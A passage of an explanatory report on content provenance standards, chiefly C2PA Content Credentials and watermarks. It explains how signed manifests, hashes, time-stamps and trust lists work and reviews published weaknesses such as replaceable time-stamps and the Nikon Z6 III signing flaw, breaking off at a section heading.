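# Content provenance standards and how they hold up under attack

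## What can provenance tell us about a piece of media?

Content provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a photograph, video, sound recording or text: who or what made it, with which device or program, and how it was later changed. Software can supply this record in two main ways. It can attach signed metadata to the file, usually under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that calls the attached record a Content Credential. It can also hide a signal, called a watermark, in the pixels or sound for a detector to read later. Interest in both methods has grown because AI programs now produce pictures that people cannot tell from photographs, and a record of origin does not depend on how convincing a picture looks.

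In July 2026, amid speculation about the health of the American senator Mitch McConnell, two pictures of him spread online. The first, which an account on X posted on 7 July, showed him on life support and was an AI-made imitation of a news photograph. *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026) reported that an online tool had found SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, in the picture, and that the watermark pointed to OpenAI's tools. The second was a genuine photograph of him with a newspaper, which his office released on 12 July. Verifying it proved harder than exposing the fake. According to *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026), some forensic tools found no trace of AI in the photograph and others reported a low probability that it was AI-made, but none could prove that it was genuine.

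### Origin, authenticity and appearance

People who ask whether a picture is "real" may want to know where the file came from, whether it shows what its caption claims, or whether it looks AI-generated. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

Provenance is the history of a file. For the 12 July photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell, it would cover whether his office released this very file, what camera took it and whether anyone has altered it since. Whether the photograph is authentic, meaning that it shows McConnell on that day and in that condition, is a separate question, and fact-checkers investigated it without a record of the file's history. Some social media users said that AI had made the photograph, others that it dated from his hospital stay in 2023. *No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023* (McCullough, 2026) reported that forensic experts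 had found no evidence of AI generation and that no earlier copy had surfaced. *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear* (Thompson, 2026) gave better evidence for the date by matching the layout of the newspaper in the photograph to the sports section of that day's *Washington Post*. It also explained that an AI program had invented the garbled print in a supposed close-up shared as proof of fakery, since enlarging the real photograph only produces larger blurs.

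Confirming that a photograph is real can leave open what it shows, especially when interpreting the scene takes expertise. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. Confirming that the photograph is real takes a good deal of work but doesn't establish whether the remnant came from an Iranian missile. Reporters at *The New York Times* had to consult experts about that. *Holding the Line* uses "authentication" for the check on the file and "verification" for the check on the scene, but other writers use these words differently, so they don't reliably indicate what a given tool does. Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) adds that a photograph can carry accurate information about when and where it was taken and still not support the claim made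 about it.

According to C2PA (2025), which develops the Content Credentials standard, a check establishes that provenance data is well formed, free from tampering and signed by a party on a known list. It does not judge whether the data is "true". Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that trust in the content therefore depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

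A classifier is a program that has learned from many examples to tell photographs from AI output. It scores a picture from its appearance alone and needs no cooperation from whoever made it, so it is often the only automatic check on generators that leave no mark. (The tool that exposed the image of 7 July read a mark that the generator had put there, so it was not a classifier.) Young and colleagues speculate that good proprietary detectors reach about 95% accuracy or more on known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. Off-the-shelf detectors do much worse, with precision below 70% in one set of hard tests that they cite.

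Even a detector that is 95% accurate can raise many false alarms when AI-made pictures are rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 pictures are AI-made and that the detector errs on 5% of each kind. It will flag about 48 AI pictures and about 48 photographs, so half of its alarms will be false. Schellmann and Kshirsagar found that reporters need to know whether to publish, and that a 70% confidence rating from a tool they cannot explain does not help them decide.

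In *AMP*, England, Malvar and colleagues (2020) predicted that detection was "destined to fail" as fakes improved, so they designed a provenance system. The prediction looks too sweeping so far, since forensic specialists still find detectors useful as one signal among several. But the inconclusive readings on the McConnell photograph fit the prediction.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

File metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture. Cameras have long written the time of exposure and other details into a block called Exif, and photo agencies add captions and credits in a format from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), the news industry's standards body. Anyone can rewrite either with ordinary software, so a date in Exif is about as reliable as a date pencilled on the back of a print. Signed metadata adds three things from cryptography.

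A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one pixel gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same hash. A reader who has the hash of a genuine photograph can test any copy against it. But a forger who alters the photograph can compute a new hash for the altered version and circulate that hash instead.

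A digital signature protects the hash. The signer holds two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. If H(f) is the hash of file f, the signer computes

s = Sign(private key, H(f))

and anyone else can compute

Verify(public key, H(f), s)

which comes out true only if the matching private key produced s and the file still has the hash that it had at signing.

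A public key is only a number and doesn't show whose it is. A forger can generate a pair of keys as easily as a senator's office can. To link a key to its owner, an organisation called a certificate authority signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a named person, company or device. The software that checks a credential, called the validator, holds a trust list of authorities and follows the chain of signatures from the photograph back to one of them. Web browsers do much the same when they open a secure site. England and colleagues distinguish integrity, which an intact signature demonstrates by showing that nothing has changed since signing, from provenance, which comes from tying the signer to an identity that the audience knows and trusts.

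Suppose the senator's office signs its photograph before release. A reader's browser recomputes the hash, checks the signature and traces the certificate. If everything passes, the reader's file matches the one the office signed, byte for byte. The reader still has to trust the office about when the photograph was taken. The maker of the life-support image could also get a certificate and sign that image, which would then pass the same checks under a different name.

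When a camera signs its own images, the reader has to trust fewer people. Apple announced such a feature for the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each camera sensor generates its own key at the factory and signs the raw pixels before they leave the hardware. Gregory, who has worked on trusted cameras for more than a decade, considers it the most reliable approach to capture yet. The signature can only confirm what light reached the sensor, and that light may have come from a screen showing another picture. Gregory notes that Apple's white paper does not specify whether the company's fraud checks test for this.

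### Signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Signed metadata can carry a detailed history of a file and will reveal any later change to either, but anyone can delete it. A watermark stays in the content through many edits and conversions, but it holds little information and a detector may misread it. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the content and compares with a database. It adds nothing to the file, so there is nothing to strip, but it can identify only content already in the database and sometimes matches two different pictures.

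Unlike a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint tolerates small changes to a file. If someone shrinks the McConnell photograph to fit a web page, its hash changes completely, but its fingerprint should stay the same or nearly so. Fingerprints are therefore useful for finding copies but can't prove that a copy is exact. The methods can also be combined, and C2PA allows a watermark or a fingerprint to be used to look up a credential that a file has lost.

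### From certifying news to labelling AI output

C2PA grew out of worries about news. At Davos in early 2019, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft showed deepfake videos to the director of a major news organisation, who asked him what anyone could do about them. Horvitz's answer, as he recounted on Microsoft's blog in 2021, was a "glass-to-glass" system that would authenticate a recording from the camera's lens to the viewer's screen. His colleagues developed this idea into AMP (Authentication of Media via Provenance). A publisher signs a manifest, a data structure holding hashes of the file and details about it, and registers it in a public ledger. A browser then finds the manifest and shows the viewer that the publisher vouches for the file. The designers expected copies to arrive without their manifests, so they added a searchable database and a watermark carrying the manifest's identifier to help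 a browser find the manifest again.

Microsoft joined the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and *The New York Times* in Project Origin to develop the idea for newsrooms. C2PA dates this to 2019, while Horvitz dates it to 2020. In late 2019, Adobe started the Content Authenticity Initiative with *The New York Times* and Twitter. The initiative focused more on creators who wanted credit for their work. In February 2021, as C2PA (2021) announced, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded the coalition to combine the two sets of technical specifications. A C2PA speaker in CSIS's *We Hold These Truths* dates the first specification to December 2021 and recalls that it focused on images and video. By September 2025, the coalition included more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals.

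Labelling AI output came later and required little change to the standard, because a manifest can record that a file came from an AI model as easily as that it came from a camera. In May 2023 Google, Midjourney and Shutterstock announced that they would signal AI-generated images. Microsoft then announced a plan to mark its own image generator's output in a form that digital certificates could verify, which IPTC observed went a step beyond Google and Midjourney. That October Adobe and its partners launched an icon for Content Credentials, which covers provenance of any kind, whether the picture came from a Leica or an AI model. PetaPixel reported the launch under the headline *Adobe Creates New Symbol That Flags Content as AI-Generated* (2023), which shows how quickly AI labelling could draw attention away from the standard's older use. Gregory reports that Google, OpenAI and TikTok were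 among the companies using the standard by 2026.

A newspaper that signs its photographs wants the signature to reach its readers, and mainly fears that somebody else will sign in its name. Provenance marks are now also used to label AI pictures, and somebody passing one off as a photograph wants the mark gone. These labels therefore have to resist removal as well as forgery, and removal is far easier.

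### Four ways of failing

A provenance mark can fail because someone removes or forges it, because it is genuine but misleading, or because it is absent or never shown.

Removing signed metadata takes no skill and often happens by accident. A screenshot does not preserve it, and many social media platforms strip it from the files they distribute. Schellmann and Kshirsagar describe a North American newsroom whose software stripped the manifest from incoming photographs. The vendor agreed to fix this, but the newsroom's publishing system did not support the standard and removed the manifest anyway. Watermarks are harder to remove. *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the watermark in the life-support image survived screenshots on several platforms, though Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to be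 able to remove even the best watermarks.

Forgery gives a file a false origin. Nobody can practically compute another party's signature without the private key, but Young and colleagues point to other weaknesses, namely stolen certificates and devices whose owners can interfere with the signing software. Either could put a valid signature on the statement that a camera took an AI-made picture. A watermark copied onto the genuine McConnell photograph would make it register as AI output. Both are reversal attacks, Young and colleagues' term for attempts to make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic.

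A reversal can also succeed with a genuine mark. If someone uses an AI tool to retouch a trivial detail of the photograph, the tool will correctly record that AI was used, and a display that reports only "AI" may lead people to dismiss the whole picture. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) found five images, all shared by politicians, that Google's tool described as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said that they were not, and Google then updated the tool. The phrase covers both invented and retouched scenes, so readers cannot tell which the tool has found.

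Finally, most files carry no mark, so a missing one is weak evidence of anything. OpenAI had joined the SynthID scheme only in May 2026, and if the life-support image had come from a generator outside the scheme, the detector would have found nothing. Honest people leave marks off too. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that photographers going into hostile places choose cameras without C2PA because they fear the metadata could help someone track them, which makes the most dangerous reporting look the least verified. Young and colleagues expect suspicion of unmarked media to grow as marks become common. Dismissing a real picture as fake already takes almost no effort, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. PolitiFact reported that in March 2026 an account on X dismissed an authentic *New York Times* photograph of crowds in Tehran as AI-generated. A credential could help answer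 such a charge if the photographer's camera made one, every program along the way kept it, and the platform showed it to viewers.

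## How does a Content Credential work?

A Content Credential, technically called a manifest, consists of statements about a file, a hash that links those statements to the file's bytes, and a digital signature over both. Cameras, editing programs and AI image generators write a manifest when they produce a file, and usually embed it in the file. A program that later edits the file writes another manifest and should keep the old ones, so a published photograph can carry a series of manifests that goes back to the camera. The rules are in version 2.3 of the standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), dated 5 January. C2PA has revised them about twice a year since December 2021, so a later version may differ in detail.

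Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera signs the picture, the photographer crops it in an editing program, and the newspaper publishes it. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a system like this, in which the camera signs still images as it captures them and compatible software can add the editing history.

### Assertions and the claim

The camera begins by writing assertions. An assertion is one labelled statement about the file, such as where the camera was or which lens it used. A thumbnail, or small copy of the picture, can also be an assertion. Two assertions are required in a standard manifest. One records whether the software created the file or opened an existing one for editing. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, creating a file includes taking a photograph, starting a blank document and generating a picture with an AI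 model. The other required assertion is the hard binding, which contains a hash of the file.

A camera and an AI model both "create" files, so the record of an action can include a field named digitalSourceType to tell them apart. Its value for the output of a generative model is trainedAlgorithmicMedia, a term from IPTC's vocabulary. C2PA (2024) presented closer links between actions and this field as a way to identify different uses of AI. The software declares the value, and the cryptography does not test whether a model made the picture. A program that enters the wrong value still produces a manifest that passes every check.

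The software then writes the claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each. It divides them into created assertions, which are the signer's own statements, and gathered assertions, which came from elsewhere, such as a caption the photographer typed. The signature protects both kinds from later changes, but the signer vouches only for the created ones. Version 2.3 allows actions to be gathered assertions, so the signer may not vouch for a signed statement about how a picture was made.

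Whether the signer vouches for a photo's location depends on where the camera records it. If the camera writes its GPS position only into the ordinary Exif block, the hard binding can protect those bytes, but the signer is not responsible for their accuracy. If the camera also puts the position into a created assertion, the signer vouches for it.

### The signature and the time-stamp

The camera now signs the claim. If a₁ to aₙ are the assertions and H is the hash function, the claim C contains

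H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)

and the signature is

s = Sign(private key, C)

The signature covers the picture indirectly. It protects the claim, which contains the hash of the hard-binding assertion, which in turn contains the hash of the picture. If a forger alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the assertion. If the forger corrects the assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger corrects the claim too, the signature fails, and the forger has to sign again under another name.

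Alongside the signature, the camera stores its certificate and any intermediate certificates that link it to a certificate authority. These use X.509, the same format as secure websites, because C2PA prefers established standards to new ones. Certificates expire, often long before people lose interest in a photograph, so the signing software should obtain a countersignature from a time-stamping authority if it can. It sends the time-stamping authority a hash computed from the signature, without the picture, and gets back a signed statement of that hash and the time.

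The time-stamp proves that the signature existed by a certain moment. A validator can then check whether the certificate was in force at that moment, and if it was, the credential can stay valid indefinitely. Without a time-stamp, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires or the issuer revokes it. A camera with no internet connection can record the time on its own clock, but a validator will not rely on that time when it checks the certificate. Another program can add a proper time-stamp later, which will show that the signature existed by then, possibly days after the photographer took the picture.

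### Hard bindings and exclusion ranges

The hard binding is an exact match between manifest and file. C2PA allows only one hard binding per manifest, which must use SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512.

The manifest's position inside the file creates a difficulty. The hash has to be in the manifest before the camera signs it, but embedding the manifest changes the file and would therefore change the hash. C2PA's solution is an exclusion range, a stretch of bytes that the hash leaves out:

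h = H(all bytes of the file outside the excluded ranges)

The software reserves space for the manifest and hashes everything outside that space. It then writes the hash into the manifest, signs the claim and fills any leftover space with padding.

Bytes in an excluded range can change without affecting the hash, so a validator must confirm that the range around the manifest holds only the manifest and its padding. If it finds anything else, it must reject the manifest. Software may also exclude ordinary metadata, which would let a picture desk correct a caption without breaking the credential. C2PA recommends hashing this metadata where possible and requires validators to report any extra exclusion, but the report is only "informational" and the file still passes. A reader can't assume that a pass covers the caption or the date in the Exif block.

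Video needs a different method, because viewers should not have to download a whole film before the first check. The software can hash the video in blocks and combine the block hashes in a Merkle tree, which hashes them together in pairs until only one or a few remain. A player can then check each block before showing it and detect blocks that are missing or out of order.

### Ingredients and redaction

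Cropping the flood picture changes the file, so the camera's hash no longer matches and the editing program has to write a new manifest. The program first validates the camera's manifest against the uncropped picture and records the result. The new manifest lists the uncropped picture as an ingredient, C2PA's term for a file that went into making another. It also records that the program opened and cropped the picture, and gives the hash of the cropped version. The editing program signs the new claim with its own key.

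The camera's manifest stays in the file, but the editing program's manifest is now the active manifest, whose hard binding applies to the current picture. A collage can have many ingredients. If one has no credential, the validator reports that ingredient's provenance as unknown without failing the collage.

Most readers will have only the cropped picture. Their validator can check the camera's signature but not its hash, because checking the hash requires the uncropped picture. For the hash check, they have to rely on the editing program, which had both files and recorded the result. Each edit adds another program that readers must trust. If the camera's thumbnail is still in the manifest, they can roughly compare it with the cropped picture by eye.

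The thumbnail in the camera's manifest may also still show a bystander whom the photographer cropped out, and the manifest's location data may reveal somebody's home. C2PA therefore allows redaction. A program that uses a file as an ingredient may delete an assertion from the ingredient's manifest or overwrite it with zeros, as long as the new claim lists the removal. A reader can tell from the label what was removed, such as a thumbnail.

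The camera's signature remains valid after the redaction because it covers the claim, which still contains the hash of the deleted assertion. But the redaction changes the camera's manifest, so the hash of the whole manifest no longer matches the one the editing program recorded. The editing program therefore also records a separate hash of the camera's signature, which the validator can use instead.

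Programs are not allowed to redact actions or hard bindings, so they can't delete an AI declaration from the actions in a manifest that remains in the file. But they may redact the reference to an ingredient, and must then also remove that ingredient's manifest if nothing else refers to it. The claim still lists the redaction, but the ingredient's details are gone.

If the newspaper publishes the cropped picture unaltered, it can add an update manifest, which has no hard binding of its own and may record the publication, a redaction or a late time-stamp. The validator follows the chain of parents back to the nearest manifest with a hash, in this case the editing program's. If the newspaper's website resizes the picture, it has to write a standard manifest with a new hash.

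### What a validator checks

C2PA does not fix the order of every step, but a check of the flood picture could run like this:

1. Find the active manifest and the claim inside it.
2. Check the time-stamp, if there is one, to establish when the certificate had to be in force.
3. Follow the certificates to an authority on the trust list, and look for evidence that the issuer has revoked any of them.
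4. Verify the signature on the claim with the public key in the signer's certificate.
5. Hash each assertion and compare the result with the claim. A missing, altered or unlisted assertion leads to rejection, unless a later claim declares that a program redacted it.
6. Check the manifests of the ingredients.
7. Hash the picture outside the excluded ranges and compare the result with the hard binding.

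Checking online whether a certificate has been revoked is optional, because the check can reveal to an outsider which file someone is viewing. Signing software can avoid this problem by storing the certificate's recent revocation status, as reported by its issuer, in the manifest.

C2PA grades manifests as well-formed, valid or trusted. A well-formed manifest follows the format's rules. A valid manifest is also unchanged since signing and has a correct signature from a certificate that was in date and not revoked. A trusted manifest meets those conditions, and its certificate leads to an authority on the trust list. The file itself is valid if its manifest is valid or trusted and its contents match the hard binding. Under these definitions, a manifest from an unknown signer can be valid. But the step-by-step rules require a validator to reject a claim if its certificates don't lead to an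 accepted authority, so products may differ in how they present such a file.

Whether a signature is trusted therefore depends largely on the list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *trust lists* explains that the official C2PA list names the authorities that issue certificates to conforming products, and that a separate list covers time-stamping authorities. An entry can have an end date, after which validators stop accepting new signatures under that authority. Validators may also add their own authorities, and users may keep a private "address book" of trusted signers, so the same photograph may be trusted in a newsroom that has added its agency's certificate but not on a public website. C2PA froze an interim trust list on 1 January 2026 but continues to recognise the certificates already on it until they expire.

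Passing validation establishes that a particular signer made the credential's created assertions about the file's bytes, except those in excluded ranges. It doesn't establish that what a photo shows really happened, such as a street flooding. Some manufacturers offer further evidence about the scene. Sony, for example, says its cameras can verify that they photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen.

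The signer is usually a hardware or software product. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA's own trust list has been for certificates issued to such products. That version also removed the fields that identified people in the record of actions. The manifest added to the flood picture by the editing program would identify that program as the signer, and the photographer's name would need separate evidence. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* defines one way to provide it. A person or organisation signs a list of the assertions they want to vouch for, and software places the signed list in the manifest. The reader has to judge that signature separately from the product's.

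### When somebody changes the file

The published flood picture might lose its credential or gain a new one on its way to a reader. These are the results that a validator should give:

| Change to the published picture | Result |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes one pixel and leaves the manifest alone | The signature is good, but the picture's hash does not match. The validator rejects the manifest. |
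| Somebody removes the manifest | The validator finds no credential and has nothing to check. |
| Somebody signs the file again and keeps the old manifests as ingredients | The validator shows the new signer, with the earlier history behind it. |
| Somebody signs the file again and discards the old manifests | The validator shows only the new signer. The file passes if that signer's certificate leads to the trust list. |

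A mismatch does not show which pixel changed or why. A website that compresses the picture to save space causes the same failure as a forger who paints out a boat. The validator may even have found a manifest that belongs to another file. C2PA advises software not to display the contents of a manifest that fails. Software that does display them must warn the viewer and must not attribute them to the signer.

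Removing a credential usually produces no warning, because the file then looks like one that never had a credential. But if the file still contains a link to a manifest stored elsewhere, the validator can fetch that manifest or report that it could not reach it. A soft binding (a watermark or fingerprint) may also help find a stored copy of the manifest.

Signing a file again is harder to detect than changing a pixel. The new signer can't alter the camera's manifest without invalidating it, but can leave it out. Nothing in the new file will show the omission, so a reader would need to find an earlier copy to discover it. Software can at least keep the history by default. In 2026, the Content Authenticity Initiative changed its signing tool to do this by adding the source file as a parent ingredient.

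### Who can get a signing certificate

If any trusted signer can replace a file's history, it matters who gets a certificate. C2PA controls this through a conformance programme. According to C2PA, the maker of a signing product must pass a conformance and security evaluation before an authority on the official trust list will issue a certificate. The product may also have to supply evidence when it enrols, such as an attestation (a signed statement by its hardware about the software it is running). C2PA publishes a list of products that have passed.

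Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, describes the evaluation. A company fills in a form, submits its application for review, has its infrastructure assessed and signs a legal agreement. At first the assessment relied on self-reported information, with independent attestation planned for later, so early approval is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

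Products differ in how well they protect their keys, so the programme assigns assurance levels. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines an assurance level as the degree of confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. Assessors consider how the product generates and stores keys and how it resists misconfiguration, abuse and attack.

Trust Over IP reported in May 2025 that the programme had defined four levels and would start with two. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* confirms that the programme launched with two levels, and names Google's Pixel 10 phone as the first device to reach the higher level. The levels therefore predate version 2.3 of the specification, and its list of changes does not mention them. The certificate authority writes the level into the signing certificate, where software can read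 it. But C2PA's definition of a trusted manifest does not depend on the level, so a plain "trusted" result may come from a product at either level.

The programme can exclude careless products, but it relies on the specification being sound, which critics dispute. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) advises against using C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

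### What version 2.3 changed

Earlier revisions did more to tighten the basic checks. Version 2.1, from September 2024, made ingredient validation compulsory and required every standard manifest to record whether its software had created or opened the file. C2PA stated that this version addressed all security vulnerabilities publicly disclosed by then. Version 2.2, from May 2025, let software add time-stamps and revocation information in an update manifest.

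Version 2.3 mainly extends the standard to new kinds of content, including live video. A broadcaster can't hash a whole programme before it ends, so it supplies evidence for one short segment at a time. It can put a manifest in each segment or sign the segments with temporary keys tied to its main certificate. The validator also checks that the segments belong to the same stream and are in the right order.

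In the new version, a manifest can also record which version of the specification its software followed and which trust list an editing program used to validate an ingredient. C2PA recommends that the record of actions indicate whether it is complete. Otherwise, a reader who sees only "cropped" can't tell whether the photographer made other edits.

The standard has also added support for plain text. Software can hide a manifest in an article as a run of Unicode characters that do not appear on the screen. The validator removes these characters, puts the remaining text into a standard form and hashes it. If somebody copies only one paragraph along with the hidden characters, the check fails because the hash covers the whole article. The validator should then indicate, if possible, that the paragraph is part of a longer signed text.

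## Does C2PA meet its own security goals?

Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) tested the checks in the C2PA standard and concluded that they do not give the protection they are meant to. Enis Golaszewski, Neal Krawetz, Alan Sherman and eight colleagues released *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* in April 2026 and revised it in June. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several public validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. A shorter summary for policymakers extends this conclusion to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

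The team started with a critical view of C2PA. UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, a web page setting out the project's aims, already described the specification as having vulnerabilities that malicious actors could exploit. Krawetz, who runs an image forensics service, has been evaluating C2PA since 2021. But most of the findings rest on tests with real files or on rules that anyone can read in the specification, so they don't depend on the team's opinion of C2PA.

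### Five goals and a formal test

Golaszewski and colleagues find only two security goals in the specification, and argue that any provenance system needs three more:

| Goal | What a conforming validator should do | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Detect tampering with the credential | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Detect changes to the file outside the exclusion ranges | C2PA |
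| Time-stamp agreement | Arrive at the same time-stamp as the camera or program that signed | The study |
| Validator consistency | Reach the same verdict as other validators that use the same version and trust lists | The study |
| Strong file integrity | Detect changes anywhere in the file, including ordinary metadata | The study |

The analysis of the standard's core used formal methods, which prove properties of a mathematical model instead of trying attacks one by one. The tool was the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. The analyst describes the messages that each honest party sends and receives, and assumes an attacker who can read, block or replace any message but cannot break the cryptography. The program starts from what one party has seen, such as a validator holding a signed photograph, and finds every essentially different way that situation could have arisen. The camera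 and the validator agree on the photograph's assertions if, in every case, the camera signed the same assertions that the validator sees. Any case where the assertions differ is a possible attack.

The model showed strong agreement on the assertions but none on the time-stamp. In a talk in February 2026, Golaszewski and Krawetz therefore credited C2PA with meeting a limited goal, preventing anyone from altering the assertions undetected. By April the team had concluded that C2PA met none of the five goals. The team reached this conclusion by considering attackers who can sign with a compromised key while validators fail to notice that the issuer has revoked the key's certificate. Such an attacker can produce any credential, which defeats all five goals.

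Whether C2PA meets its own two goals thus depends largely on whether attackers can obtain a key. C2PA's threat model assumes that they have none, though they may try to get one. Shostack + Friends' *C2PA Threat Modeling*, a mostly favourable review, points out that the model also lists a stolen signing key as a threat, which contradicts the assumption. The February verdict seems fair to the cryptographic core. The April verdict is closer to the truth for the system people use, because that system relies on revoking certificates when something goes wrong, as happened in September 2025.

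### Time-stamps that anyone can replace

The flaw lies in what the camera and the time-stamping authority each sign. If C is the claim, s the camera's signature and T the time, then

s = Sign(camera's key, C)

t = Sign(authority's key, (H(s), T))

The time-stamp t depends on s, but neither C nor s depends on t. Anyone who has the file can therefore replace its time-stamp with another valid one, and the camera's signature still verifies. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to a signed image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original.

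An honest timestamping authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement timestamp would normally be later than the original. An attacker could not use it to make a picture created today appear to have existed last year, but could cast doubt on an authentic photograph of a flood by making it appear to have been signed after the water had gone down.

The study lists time-stamp agreement among the goals that C2PA never claimed, which is slightly too favorable to C2PA. C2PA's threat model states that validation will detect attempts to tamper with provenance data, including everything stored in a manifest, and the time-stamp is usually stored there. C2PA could answer that the standard deliberately lets other parties add time-stamps later, so a new one isn't a sign of tampering. But then a validator should present the date as the latest the signature could have been made, not as the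 time of signing.

Validators don't have to check for conflicting times either. When C2PA version 2.3 lets a validator use time-stamps from a later manifest, the validator is to try them until one passes and ignore the rest. The same version has an optional field for the signer's own clock time, which the signature does protect. But a validator may skip that field, and a discrepancy produces only an informational message.

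The study's proposed fix is to put signed evidence of the time into an assertion. The claim would then contain a hash of that evidence, so replacing the evidence would invalidate the credential, just as altering the location does.

### Revoked certificates and the Nikon Z6 III

A certificate authority revokes a certificate when it learns that the certificate's key or the product using it is no longer trustworthy. To check for revocation, a validator can use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to query the status of a single certificate, or download the full certificate revocation list and search it locally. C2PA supports only OCSP, and makes the online query optional to protect viewers' privacy.

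Golaszewski and colleagues object that a revocation list would solve the privacy problem, since a validator that downloads the whole list does not reveal which certificate it is checking. Their other measurements weaken the privacy argument further. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, recounts that websites that check uploaded files receive the whole file and the user's IP address. Even verification on the user's own machine contacted a server every minute during a session, which could reveal when and for how long an investigator examined a file.

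A flaw in a Nikon camera tested revocation under C2PA. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III sign photographs under C2PA, a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. On 4 September PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several pictures into one. The camera would accept a picture from a body without C2PA and sign the result as its own. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that Horshack did not need to break the cryptography. The key stayed inside the camera and the signature was genuine.

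Nikon suspended the service, according to a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). This stopped new cameras from obtaining certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner did not synchronise it with Nikon's cloud. Horshack then got his Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen, so a check for flat subjects in front of the lens would not have caught it.

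Later that month Nikon told customers by email that it was invalidating every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that credentials on pictures already taken "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their credentials too. In C2PA's threat model, by contrast, revocation applies only to signatures made after a certain date, and earlier ones stay valid. That works when a key is stolen on a known day, but the Nikon flaw had existed since the launch, so no date separated good signatures from bad ones.

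The pug picture still passed verification. The open-source C2PA software could check for revoked certificates but, PetaPixel reported, did not do so by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his pictures failed, and he asked the maintainers of one widely used tool to make it the default. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

Months later Golaszewski and colleagues loaded the picture into two conforming validators. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and a tool called Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. (The study dates the revocation to November 2025, but Horshack's forced check had already failed by 22 September, so at least his certificate must have gone earlier.)

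Nikon's firmware caused the forgery, but optional revocation checks let the image keep passing as valid after the certificate was revoked. Under C2PA, a manifest is valid only if its certificate has not been revoked, so a validator that reports "valid" without checking has not tested every condition. The validator must record internally that it skipped the check, but an ordinary user may never see that message. Storing the revocation status in the file at signing would not have helped, because the certificate was still good when the camera signed the pug image.

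The study recommends compulsory checks by a method that protects privacy. Operators of large deployments would still have to work out how to revoke a device. Google's Pixel 10 phones, for example, use a new key and certificate for every photograph so that nobody can link two pictures through their keys (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). If a phone were compromised, Google would have to find and revoke every certificate it had issued to that phone, which is harder in a system built to keep photographs unlinkable. A revocation list with an entry for every photograph could also grow very long.

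### Validators that disagree

Validators disagreed in other cases besides the pug. Golaszewski and colleagues found that validators could disagree even about whether a picture was AI-generated. They blame missing version information, permissive rules, and certification that does not examine how a product works.

Two validators can follow C2PA's rules, read the same manifest and show different histories. Under version 2.3 of the specification, a validator must support at least one version of the standard and may treat any element from a version it does not support as absent. This keeps old software useful when new features arrive.

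An audit of AI video services shows how much the choice of policy matters, even for specialists. The verifier in *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) accepts a credential from a signer outside the trust lists only if separate checks tie the certificate to an expected issuer. An earlier, looser check ignored the warning that the signer was not on a trust list for 173 manifests from the video generator Seedance, and it enforced no rule about who had signed them. Seedance's credentials also had no independent time-stamp, only the time stated by the signer. For all 187 clips in the audit, the stated time fit the period in which the auditors had requested the video, but an ordinary recipient has no record of the request to compare it with.

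Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to require consistent results. A shared set of difficult test files, with the correct verdict for each, would be one way to enforce this.

### The Pixel's unprotected location

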